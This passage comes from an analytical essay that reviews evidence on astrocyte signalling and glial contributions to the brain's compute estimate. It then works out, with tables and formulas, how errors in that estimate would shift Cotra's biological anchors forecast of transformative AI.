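Two papers published in 2010 then reported opposite results on whether astrocyte calcium affects long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength that many neuroscientists think is important for memory. Henneberger and colleagues filled astrocytes in the hippocampus with a chemical that holds calcium steady. LTP failed at nearby synapses, and adding D-serine restored it. Agulhon and colleagues used genetic methods either to remove the main source of astrocyte calcium or to raise calcium artificially, and neither affected LTP.

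In 2018, the *Journal of Neuroscience* published two opposing reviews of gliotransmission. Todd Fiacco and Ken McCarthy argued that it does not occur under normal conditions. In *Gliotransmission*, Savtchouk and Volterra argued that it does, in several forms that researchers do not yet understand well.

Much of the disagreement concerns mice that lack IP3R2, a protein that releases calcium from stores inside astrocytes. Early studies suggested that deleting it removed nearly all of the cells' calcium signals. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* notes that ordinary excitatory transmission did not change noticeably in slices of these animals' hippocampus. If calcium in astrocytes controlled the release of transmitters that neurons depend on, deleting IP3R2 should have had some effect.

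Savtchouk and Volterra reply that deleting IP3R2 leaves many calcium signals intact. Early studies measured the large signals that were easiest to see, but later imaging showed that most calcium activity is in the thin outer branches, close to synapses, and that much of it continues without IP3R2. Results from mice lacking IP3R2 are good evidence against a major role for the large signals in ordinary transmission, but weak evidence against a role for local ones.

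The experiments that raised calcium artificially are open to a similar objection. Researchers gave astrocytes a foreign receptor and activated it with a drug, which raised calcium through most of the cell for minutes. Natural signals are mostly brief, local and unsynchronized. Savtchouk and Volterra cite a study in which repeated short rises made astrocytes release transmitter many times, while one long rise made them release it once.

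This objection is reasonable, but it makes gliotransmission harder to disprove, because any failed experiment might have used the wrong pattern of calcium. Fiacco and McCarthy also point out that the methods used to demonstrate gliotransmission were crude. If crude stimulation worked in those experiments, it is odd that it should fail in others.

Astrocytes may be able to release glutamate but seldom receive the right stimulus to do so. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* describes experiments in which freeing calcium inside astrocytes triggered glutamate release, while activating several kinds of astrocyte receptor did not. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* suggests that release also requires other factors, such as inflammatory molecules, which may be too scarce in healthy tissue. If so, glutamate release from astrocytes would matter more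 in injury and disease than in normal thought.

The two sides also disagree about whether astrocytes have the machinery to release glutamate. Surveys of gene activity failed to find the proteins that load glutamate into vesicles, but Volterra's group and others reported seeing such vesicles under the electron microscope. These findings could be reconciled if only some astrocytes have the vesicles, as Volterra's laboratory later argued in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS* (de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues, 2023). If one astrocyte in twenty released glutamate, for example, a survey that pooled many cells could easily miss the proteins, and whether an experiment detected release might depend on where the researchers looked.

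*Astrocyte control of the entorhinal cortex‐dentate gyrus circuit*, a review that defends gliotransmission, also relies on newer studies of gene activity in single cells. It is more plausible that only a specialised minority of astrocytes release glutamate than that all of them do, but a minority would probably have less effect on the brain as a whole.

The case for slow adjustment doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. The fish and mouse experiments tested the source of ATP more directly than most earlier work tested the source of glutamate. Their results are hard to reconcile with the broad claim that only neurons release signalling molecules in response to calcium, but they don't show that astrocytes send fast signals to individual synapses.

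### Could astrocytes process detailed information?

An astrocyte that tracked individual synapses would have to respond quickly enough to tell one burst of activity from the next. The processes that researchers have measured cover a wide range of speeds:

| Process | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Astrocytes take up glutamate | Milliseconds | *ASTROGLIA* |
| Astrocytes signal to neurons, by all reported routes | Hundreds of milliseconds to several minutes | Savtchouk and Volterra |
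| Mouse synapses weaken when noradrenaline fibres fire | Begins within 20 seconds and ends within 2 minutes after firing stops | Lefton and colleagues |
| Calcium and ATP return to normal after a failed swim in zebrafish | Tens of seconds | Chen and colleagues |
| Fly astrocytes begin to respond to dopamine after tyramine | About 3 minutes | Guttenplan and colleagues |

The best-established astrocyte signals are among the slowest. As a rough illustration, 100,000 synapses around one astrocyte would receive 10,000 to 100,000 spikes a second at the firing rates Carlsmith uses. A calcium signal that filled the whole astrocyte for 20 seconds would overlap with 200,000 to 2 million spikes. It could reflect how active the area had been, but not which synapses had been active or in what order.

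Local calcium signals are a better candidate for detailed processing. Savtchouk and Volterra describe three-dimensional imaging, including in awake mice, that showed huge numbers of small, fast events scattered through an astrocyte's outer branches. If each event responded to a few synapses and changed them in turn, one astrocyte might contain thousands of partly separate units, much as a neuron might contain many dendritic subunits. But events in different places count as separate computations only if they affect neurons separately.

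Covelo and Araque (2018) report some evidence that a single astrocyte can distinguish patterns of neuronal activity and release different transmitters in response. These transmitters have different effects on transmission at what appear to be single synapses. This is closer to detailed processing than anything in the noradrenaline experiments, but the evidence is weaker because it depends on the kind of transmitter release that Fiacco and McCarthy dispute.

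Other results suggest that astrocytes lose much of the detail in the signals they receive. *Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes* reports that brief puffs of glutamate or GABA, delivered to a small part of one astrocyte, changed calcium activity over a wide area, including in neighbouring astrocytes. The change lasted long after the puff ended. The pattern of spread differed between the two transmitters, so the astrocytes kept some information about which one had arrived. But a response that spreads across several cells and outlasts its cause is poorly suited to giving a particular synapse feedback about its own recent activity.

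## How much could glia add to the brain's compute estimate?

The evidence so far suggests that including glia would raise the brain's compute estimate by less than a factor of two. There are about as many glia as neurons, they use little energy, and most of their known signals are slow. But an astrocyte touches many synapses and might do something different at each one, which weakens each of these arguments. If astrocytes work as one recent theory of memory proposes, the factor could be several hundred.

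### As many glia as neurons

The human brain has about 1e11 glia and about 1e11 neurons, according to a direct count cited in AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* (2015). AI Impacts could find no research behind the popular claim that glia outnumber neurons ten to one.

The ratio of glia to neurons varies across the brain. Carlsmith gives about three glia per neuron for the cerebral cortex. But a 2016 review he cites puts the ratio at no more than two in the cortex's grey matter, which contains most of its synapses. The higher figure may include the white matter underneath, which consists mainly of axons and the glia around them.

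Astrocytes make up perhaps 20% to 40% of glia, or 17 to 34 billion cells. These counts date from 2016 or earlier, and Carlsmith warns that the shares of different glial types may be unreliable. A round figure of 2e10 astrocytes is precise enough for the calculations below.

Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that including glia would double the compute estimate, which he considered small beside errors of many orders of magnitude elsewhere in the estimate. This assumes that there are as many glia as neurons and that each glial cell takes as much compute as a neuron. If only astrocytes process information, the total rises by about a fifth. But nobody has shown that a glial cell and a neuron need similar amounts of compute, so the factor of two is only a rough guess.

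*Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) notes that models of brain networks generally leave glia out, but this is weaker evidence about how much glia compute. Some neuroscientists think glia can be left out. Anthony Zador, for example, told Carlsmith that glia matter for understanding disease but not for the brain's computing. Others may leave glia out because they lack the data to model them.

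### A small share of the energy

In *Quantitative imaging of energy expenditure in human brain*, Zhu, Qiao and colleagues (2012) used magnetic resonance to measure how fast living brains use ATP in grey and white matter. According to Carlsmith, they estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. On their figures, neurons account for 96% of the energy used in the cortex's grey matter and 68% in white matter.

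Zhu and colleagues derived each cell's energy use from that of the tissue by assuming that each type of cell uses about the same energy wherever it is. That is doubtful for neurons, whose axons can use energy in white matter far from the cell body. The 3% figure also averages astrocytes with other non-neuronal cells. If astrocytes were a fifth of the non-neuronal cells in grey matter and accounted for all the energy those cells use, each astrocyte would use about 15% as much energy as a neuron.

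Other evidence suggests a small share, though perhaps not as small as 4%. In the energy budget by Peter Lennie that Carlsmith used to check firing rates, maintaining glia's resting voltage takes 10% of the cortex's energy, while neurons' resting voltages and spikes take 54%. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates. We would expect this if neurons used most of the energy, but also if each neuron came with a fixed amount of energy-intensive glia.

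AI Impacts argues that if glia did much more computing than neurons, they would probably use at least comparable energy. If they could compute for far less, evolution should have filled more of the brain with them. AI Impacts calls this mild evidence, which seems right, because energy is a loose guide to computing:

- Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, note that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly to processing information. In slices from young rats, rebuilding the cells' internal skeleton and making fats took much of the rest.
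- Spikes have to travel quickly, often over long distances. A chemical signal that crosses a few micrometres might do useful processing for much less energy.
- *Five energy metabolism pathways show distinct regional distributions and lifespan trajectories* reports that astrocytes seem to favour glycolysis, which breaks down glucose without oxygen, though researchers still debate how neurons and astrocytes divide the work. Glycolysis happens outside mitochondria, so studies that use mitochondria to locate energy use could miss some of what astrocytes do.

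If compute did follow energy, glia would add about 4% on Zhu's figures for grey matter and 19% on Lennie's.

### Slow signals and quiet neurons

AI Impacts also argues that glia signal too slowly to carry much information. It cites a 1998 experiment in which Newman and Zahs prodded glia in a rat's retina and set off calcium waves. The waves moved at about 14 micrometres a second, roughly a million times slower than spikes. The largest were 400 micrometres across, so they would have taken about 15 seconds to spread from centre to edge.

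The speed of a calcium wave matters less if an astrocyte responds to a synapse and acts on it in the same place. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study that found calcium responses in astrocytes about 120 milliseconds after activity in neurons, and a 2011 study in which astrocytes detected the activity of single synapses. Many other calcium signals take seconds, and some need sustained stimulation.

A spike lasts about a millisecond, but a neuron fires only once every 1 to 10 seconds at Carlsmith's average rates. An astrocyte that registered one change per second at each synapse would therefore need updating at least as often as the synapse does in the spike-count estimate.

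The slowness of calcium signals still limits how much each one can convey. A spike could arrive in any of the 1,000 milliseconds in a second, so its timing could carry about 10 bits. If a calcium signal's timing is precise only to the nearest 100 milliseconds, it has ten possible arrival times in a second and could carry about 3 bits. A model of a slow signal can also update less often. Ten updates a second should be enough to follow a response that takes about 120 milliseconds to begin, whereas many neuron models need 1,000.

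### One update for every synapse

We can estimate the compute for detailed processing by astrocytes without knowing how many astrocytes there are:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × astrocyte updates per synapse per second × FLOP per update

An update might fade the old calcium level, add the new signal and adjust the synapse, which takes about 3 FLOP. A range of 1 to 10 allows for simpler and more complicated rules. These sums are illustrations:

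| Updates per synapse per second | FLOP per update | FLOP/s with 1e14 synapses | FLOP/s with 1e15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| 1 | 10 | 1e15 | 1e16 |
| 10 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e16 |
| 10 | 10 | 1e16 | 1e17 |

If astrocytes update every synapse once a second, they add 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, and ten updates a second add 1e15 to 1e17. The highest figure equals the top of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, but it assumes that every synapse has its own fast astrocyte signal. *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) reports that astrocytes wrap at most about 60% of hippocampal synapses.

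Multiplying by the number of synapses also avoids the common mistake of multiplying the number of astrocytes by an estimate of how many synapses each one covers. If all 2e10 astrocytes covered two million synapses each, the highest estimate for a human astrocyte, the total would be 4e16, or 40 to 400 times the number of synapses in the brain. Even at 270,000 synapses each, the bottom of the range that Kozachkov and colleagues give, the total would be 5.4e15. Neighbouring astrocytes' territories overlap little, so counting the same synapses twice can't explain the excess.

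The average human astrocyte must cover far fewer than two million synapses, because dividing 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by 2e10 astrocytes gives only 5,000 to 50,000 each. The two-million figure may describe only the largest astrocytes in areas dense with synapses, while astrocytes in white matter have few synapses to cover. The figure is also extrapolated from cell size and synapse density. Human astrocytes are about three times as wide as those of rodents, which would give them 27 times the volume. If a rodent astrocyte covers 100,000 synapses, a human one could cover 2.7 million at the same density, but this is weak evidence about the average cell.

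### An astrocyte as part of a transformer

Kozachkov and colleagues suggest a specific computation that astrocytes might do. Their 2023 model uses neurons and an astrocyte to imitate self-attention, the step in which a transformer decides how much each word in a text should influence its processing of the current one. The weight on word i is

weight = exp(kᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q)

where kᵢ is a list of numbers representing word i, q is a list representing what the current word calls for, and the dot product measures how well they match. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. That is hard for a synapse to do, because the sum depends on every word and a synapse has direct access only to its own two neurons.

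In the model, the astrocyte supplies the sum:

1. As each word arrives, synapses change to store it. The connections from neurons to the astrocyte also change, keeping a running total of the neurons' activity.
2. When the network processes the current word, the astrocyte's branches average their calcium. The resulting level, p, is approximately proportional to the sum in the formula.
3. The astrocyte divides the strength of the synapses it wraps by p.

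In simulations, the network closely matched a transformer's output once its hidden layer was 5 to 10 times as wide as the list of numbers representing each word. The astrocyte's slowness is an advantage here. Krotov told MIT News that the astrocyte is a kind of memory buffer that can hold and combine information as it comes in.

This role might need little compute. Suppose, using invented sizes, that 1,000 hidden neurons connect to 100 output neurons. Their 100,000 synapses take 200,000 FLOP each time the network processes a word. Simulating the calcium in every branch separately would take about another 200,000 FLOP. But the branches all reach the same level, so a programmer could calculate it once with 1,000 multiply-adds and then divide the 100 outputs by it. That takes 2,100 FLOP, or about 1% extra.

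Kozachkov and colleagues also show that neurons could do the same job without an astrocyte if one inhibitory neuron divided the signals from the hidden layer. Neuroscientists disagree about whether inhibition can divide signals in this way. The astrocyte version needs connections from neurons to astrocytes that change as quickly as words arrive. Nobody has observed these connections changing in less than a second, though this may be because calcium imaging is not yet good enough.

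### Memories inside an astrocyte

A later paper, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2025), makes the bolder claim that astrocytes could store memories themselves. Its model starts from the Hopfield network, which stores patterns in the connections between pairs of neurons and can recover a whole pattern from part of it. The number of patterns a Hopfield network can hold grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of neurons.

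The new model has three linked parts. In outline, leaving out constants, the equations are:

change in neuron i = −leak + Σⱼ (strength of synapse ij × activity of neuron j)

change in synapse ij = −leak + activity of i × activity of j + signal from branch ij

change in branch ij = −leak + Σₖₗ (Tᵢⱼₖₗ × signal from branch kl) + strength of synapse ij

Branch ij is the part of the astrocyte around the synapse between neurons i and j. T sets how strongly calcium in one branch affects another, and it stores the memories. Once the system settles, the strength of each synapse depends on the activity of neurons elsewhere in the network, so the astrocyte in effect creates connections among four neurons at a time.

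The number of memories that connections of this kind can store grows with N³. The model has about N² parts (neurons, synapses and branches), so it can store about N memories per part. In an earlier design that used extra neurons instead of an astrocyte, this ratio stayed constant as the network grew. MIT's *Overlooked cells might explain the human brain's huge storage capacity* presents the astrocyte model's capacity as a possible explanation for how much people can remember.

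The gain depends on what we count as a part. Kozachkov and colleagues calculate that storing K patterns of N bits takes about KN adjustable numbers, whether these are in synapses or in links between branches. For a network of 1,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| | Hopfield network | Neuron–astrocyte network |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e6 | 1e6 |
| Astrocyte branches | 0 | 1e6 |
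| Links between branches | 0 | 1e12 |
| Patterns stored | 1e3 | 1e9 |
| Bits stored | 1e6 | 1e12 |
| Bits per adjustable number | About 1 | About 1 |

The astrocyte stores a million times as many patterns because it has a million times as many adjustable links. It reaches full capacity only if every branch has a separate link to every other branch. Calcium spreads through the cell's branches, so signals between distant branches would share much of the same route. This makes it hard to see how the cell could adjust a trillion links independently. Kozachkov and colleagues leave this question to future experiments. Their model also works if only neighbouring branches interact, but it then stores less.

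So far the model has been tested only in simulations. In one, the network stored 25 small images, and retrieval was shown for four of them. In another, it learned to fill in images with about 40% of the pixels missing. Twenty-five patterns are too few to test whether capacity grows with N³, because an image of this kind needs at least a thousand neurons, and even a Hopfield network's capacity grows with its number of neurons.

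Evidence from animals is indirect. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, a review, describes work by Williamson and colleagues showing that groups of astrocytes active during learning become active again during recall. This suggests that astrocytes take part in memory, but the information could still be stored in the synapses. Kozachkov and colleagues propose testing their model by blocking the movement of calcium within astrocytes, which it predicts would impair recall. The test would need to control for any loss of the astrocytes' support for neurons, since that could also impair recall.

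### More memory or more FLOP/s?

If astrocytes store memories, a machine that matched the brain might need more memory without needing many more FLOP/s. Adding a disk to a computer increases its storage but doesn't make its processor faster. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the machine has enough memory, so needing more storage would not by itself change his figure.

Using the stored information does take compute, and the amount depends on how many links between astrocyte branches a model has to process. With 1e14 synapses, each with its own astrocyte branch, and 2 FLOP per link per second, modelling the brain's astrocytes would take 2e15 FLOP/s if each branch interacts with ten neighbours. If each branch interacts with all of the roughly 5,000 branches in its cell, it would take 1e18 FLOP/s and 5e17 stored numbers, 5,000 times the number of synapses.

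A computer might avoid most of that arithmetic by indexing the memories and looking up only those that resemble the current input. Recall may also happen less than once a second in most of the brain. The 1e18 figure is therefore a better estimate of the compute needed to simulate the model directly than of the compute needed to remember as much.

### Oligodendrocytes and their precursors

Other glia seem unlikely to change the estimate much. Oligodendrocytes make myelin, the insulation around many axons, and can respond to activity in those axons. Changes in myelin could affect learning by altering how fast spikes travel. But even if a model used 1,000 FLOP to adjust each of 1e11 axons every hour, the average would be only about 3e10 FLOP/s.

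The cells that develop into oligodendrocytes are more like neurons. They receive signals at synapses, can produce spikes and can influence transmission between neurons. According to figures Carlsmith cites, they make up 2% to 3% of cells in grey matter and 8% to 9% in white matter. If they were 8% of all the brain's cells and each took as much compute as a neuron, they would add about 16% to the compute estimate for neurons.

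### From a few per cent to a factor of 700

The table starts from the same 1e14 synapses and 1.4e15 FLOP/s used for dendrites, so that the multipliers can be compared. Its multipliers are illustrative alternatives and aren't meant to be multiplied together.

The best-supported role for astrocytes, slow adjustment, takes little compute. A model could update each astrocyte's state ten times a second at 100 FLOP per update, for a total of 2e13 FLOP/s. Applying the result to each arriving spike would take another 1e14 FLOP/s. Together these would add about 9% to the brain's compute estimate.

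A multiplier between 1 and 2 fits the evidence best. This range covers slow adjustment by glia and allows for some detailed processing at individual synapses. The number of synapses matters more if astrocytes update each one often. With 1e15 synapses, the estimate without glia would be 2.3e15 FLOP/s, and ten updates per synapse per second at 10 FLOP each would multiply it by about 44 instead of 8.

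| Assumption about glia | Multiplier | Total FLOP/s | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glia only support neurons | 1 | 1.4e15 | Poorly as biology, though it gives nearly the same total as slow adjustment |
| Compute follows energy use | 1.04 to 1.2 | 1.5e15 to 1.7e15 | Moderately, because energy is a loose guide to computing |
| Each astrocyte slowly adjusts all its synapses together | 1.1 | 1.5e15 | Well, from experiments on noradrenaline in fish and mice |
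| Each astrocyte takes as much compute as a neuron | 1.2 | 1.7e15 | Weakly, because nobody has measured the compute per cell |
| Each synapse needs one astrocyte update a second, at 10 FLOP | 1.7 | 2.4e15 | Plausible if local calcium signals affect synapses separately |
| Every glial cell takes as much compute as a neuron | 2 | 2.8e15 | Weakly, as a round allowance that matches Kording's estimate |
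| Each astrocyte branch interacts with ten neighbours once a second | 2.4 | 3.4e15 | Weakly, because the memory model is untested in animals |
| Each synapse needs ten astrocyte updates a second, at 10 FLOP | 8 | 1.1e16 | Weakly, because it treats the fastest known signals as typical |
| Each astrocyte branch interacts with every other branch in its cell once a second | 700 | 1e18 | Very weakly, because nobody has shown that such links exist |

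## How far does an error in the brain estimate move an AI timeline?

If the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s were 1,000 times too low, correcting it would delay the best-known brain-based forecast by roughly three to ten years. The delay would be this short because the computing power available for training AI has been growing several-fold every year.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, then projects when a developer could afford that much computation. TAI means software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

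### From the brain to a training run

Cotra draws on Carlsmith's work and takes 1e15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain. She multiplies it by ten because she judges that the AI designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain. This gives 1e16 FLOP per subjective second (one second of the system's experience when it runs at human speed).

She then estimates the number of parameters, because larger networks need more training data. Most networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expects that 0.1 to 10 runs a second would be enough to match a person's speed. From these ranges she settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3e14 parameters, similar to the number of synapses in the brain.

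The training compute is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples, with K a constant fitted to existing systems. H is the effective horizon length, or the number of subjective seconds each example takes. Epoch AI, a research group that summarised the forecast, describes H as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. For writing grammatical English, that may be about one word. For learning difficult new skills, it could be months.

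Cotra gives a small example, a network that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters, with K at 1,700:

1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

At the 2020 prices she uses, that would have cost about $200 million.

For transformative AI, she considers six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity:

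- **Three neural-network anchors** use the formula above with 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and 3e14 parameters. They differ only in the horizon, which has a median of 32 seconds for the short version, about nine hours for the medium and about a year for the long.
- **The genome anchor** uses the same 1e16 but only 7.5e8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its horizon averages about five years. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes instead of through all possible brains.
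- **The lifetime anchor** multiplies the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s by the 1e9 seconds it takes to reach about age 32, which gives 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by another 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do.
- **The evolution anchor** adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons.

She gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight, at 30%, because she thinks engineers could probably find ways to avoid giving a system years of experience per example. She gives the lifetime anchor only 5%. OpenAI had trained the language model GPT-3 on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and it was still far from transformative. If a lifetime's worth of computation were nearly enough, she argues, some company would probably have made a lot of money from it already. She reserves the last 10% for the possibility that even evolution's total computation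 would be too little.

### How each anchor responds to a higher brain figure

The anchors that use the human brain's FLOP/s have 80% of the weight, but their sensitivity to that figure differs. In the lifetime and genome anchors, training compute rises in proportion to it. In the neural-network anchors, training compute rises faster, because a higher brain figure also means more parameters, which require more data. Multiplying the model's FLOP/s and parameter count by the same factor multiplies training compute by that factor to the power of 1.8. Cotra rounds this to about two orders of magnitude of training compute for each order of magnitude in the model's FLOP/s.

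A 1,000-fold increase in the brain figure therefore adds 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250,000. The last column in this table is illustrative and assumes that nothing else in the forecast changes.

| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | Median if the brain figure rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e27 | 1e30 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 3e36 |
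| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 3e36 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 8e39 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 3e43 |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 1e41 |

The evolution anchor stays the same because Cotra bases it on nematodes, which are tiny worms. She estimates that about 1e21 of them are alive at any time and that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, for a total of 1e25 FLOP/s. Over the 1e16 seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 1e41 FLOP. All living humans together perform nearly as much, at 7e24 FLOP/s, but there have been billions of humans for only a tiny part of that time. The anchor would rise if the correction applied to worms' neurons too.

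Some accounts, including Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), give 1e45 FLOP for this anchor. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) traces the higher figure to a different calculation by Ege Erdil, who converted the energy the Earth has received from the Sun into FLOP at the physical limit set by Landauer's principle. Ahuja and Schmidt think it is more realistic to use the brain's own efficiency, which gives 6e40 FLOP. Their version depends on the human brain estimate, because a higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s at the same 20 watts means more FLOP per unit of energy. The disagreement hardly affects the median forecast, since both figures are well above it.

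A large enough increase in the brain estimate would also conflict with other parts of the forecast. If the estimate rose 1,000-fold, the long-horizon anchor would be about 250 times higher than the evolution anchor. But Cotra thinks there is a 90% chance that evolution's total compute or less would be enough. A forecaster who still agreed with her would have to limit the increase or give the long-horizon anchor less weight.

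The lifetime anchor, by contrast, would become more plausible. Cotra rules out training compute below about 1e23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind used for its game-playing system AlphaStar, and partly discounts anything up to 1e27. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moves its median to 1e28. If the anchor were centred on 1e30, much less of its probability would fall in the range she discounts. The lifetime anchor is the lowest, so giving it more weight would offset some of the delay.

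The exponent of 1.8 may also be too high for the errors that dendrites could cause. It is based on the assumption that a network with more FLOP/s has proportionally more parameters. But a dendrite's shape and channels could add computation without adding learned parameters, since learning mostly changes synapses. If the number of parameters stayed at 3e14, a 1,000-fold increase in FLOP/s would raise training compute only 1,000-fold.

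Astrocytes could have the opposite effect if they store memories. If they multiplied the number of learned values by 5,000 without adding any FLOP/s, training compute would still rise by a factor of 5,000^0.8, or about 900, because the system would need more data.

The 0.8 exponent is uncertain. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the best amount of training data for a language model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. That would raise the combined exponent from 1.8 to 2, and a 1,000-fold error in the brain estimate would add six orders of magnitude instead of 5.4.

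### Converting orders of magnitude into years

Developers can train a better system by using more chips or by finding algorithms that need fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the delay is

delay in years = added orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

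According to Alexander, Cotra's forecast implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but it actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 (1.03 orders of magnitude). If training requires 1,000 times more compute, the timeline therefore lengthens by 3 ÷ 0.56 = 5.4 years at the slower rate and 2.9 years at the faster one.

The table applies the formula to several possible errors in the brain estimate. In the proportional columns, training compute rises by the same factor as the brain estimate. The other columns use the exponent of 1.8.

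| Increase in brain FLOP/s | Proportional, 3.6× a year | Proportional, 10.7× a year | Exponent 1.8, 3.6× a year | Exponent 1.8, 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.3 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 1.0 years | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 3.6 years | 1.9 years | 6.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 1,000 | 5.4 years | 2.9 years | 9.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 1.4 million | 11.0 years | 6.0 years | 19.9 years | 10.7 years |

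The best-supported multipliers were 1 to 5 for dendrites and 1 to 2 for glia. Even a tenfold increase, the product of the two upper figures, delays the timeline by only one to about three years. The last row corresponds to giving every neuron its own seven-layer convolutional network. This would add a decade or two in the neural-network anchors, but it is the least supported assumption about dendrites.

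These delays apply only if the whole error carries over to the estimate of how much computation AI needs. A forecaster might instead conclude that engineers can match the brain with less computation than it uses. GPT-3's abilities in 2020 did not depend on how much computation neurons perform, so a higher brain estimate would make existing AI systems look more efficient by comparison. That would be a reason to reduce Cotra's tenfold allowance for inefficient AI designs.

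### Growth that speeds up or slows down

The formula fails if the growth rate changes before developers have covered the extra orders of magnitude. Spending on training runs has grown quickly, but it can't keep multiplying once a single run costs a noticeable share of a large country's economic output. After that, growth would depend mainly on cheaper chips and better algorithms. If effective compute only doubled each year, 3 extra orders of magnitude would take 10 years and 5.4 would take 18. An error in the brain estimate therefore moves the timeline more if it raises the compute requirement above what developers can reach while spending is still growing quickly.

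In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model to include the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. His report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, compares the training compute needed for two levels of AI. The lower level could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks people are paid for, weighted by economic value, and the higher level could do all of them. He estimates that the higher level needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute.

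Open Philanthropy's version of the report uses 20% as the starting point because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, while AI that could do 50% of tasks might already be transforming the economy.

At a constant growth rate of 10.7 times a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 3.9 years. In Davidson's model it can take less time, because AI systems that do part of the work also help improve chips and algorithms. The effect of an error in the brain estimate then depends on which part of the path it lengthens.

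If correcting the brain figure raises the training compute needed for both levels 1,000-fold, the gap between them stays the same, but AI takes longer to reach the lower level. Most of the delay comes before AI can help much with research, so the constant-growth formula should be roughly right.

Alternatively, if only the higher level needs 1,000 times more compute, the gap widens from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 10 million, and AI helps developers a lot with the extra increase. In a 2025 rerun of the model by John Crox, effective compute grew by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. At that pace, the three extra orders of magnitude would take about seven months.

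The second case seems more realistic now than it did in 2020. Forecasters can observe which tasks AI systems do at a given level of training compute, so they no longer need the brain figure to estimate the lower level. That figure could still affect their estimate for AI that does everything. But the seven-month figure depends on AI research speeding up as much as the model predicts, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could prevent that.

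### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from around 2050 to about 2040, but a new estimate of the brain's FLOP/s was not among her main reasons. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if it couldn't yet do most other science. That made short training horizons more plausible. She also found that computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed, a difference equal to about 1.8 years of growth at her original rate.

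By early 2026, many forecasters expected human-level AI much sooner than 2050. Alexander concluded that the difference came mainly from an error in estimating algorithmic progress. His figures for yearly growth are below, except the forecast for physical compute, which is his 3.6 divided by 1.3.

| | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
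| Algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest seems to come from the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson both left out. Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly close.

Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could improve their methods directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet test them on a transformative system. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

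According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so it was a poor guide to progress in the most advanced AI.

Two critics had seen parts of this problem earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast depended on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also argued that the model's range of dates was too narrow because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices.

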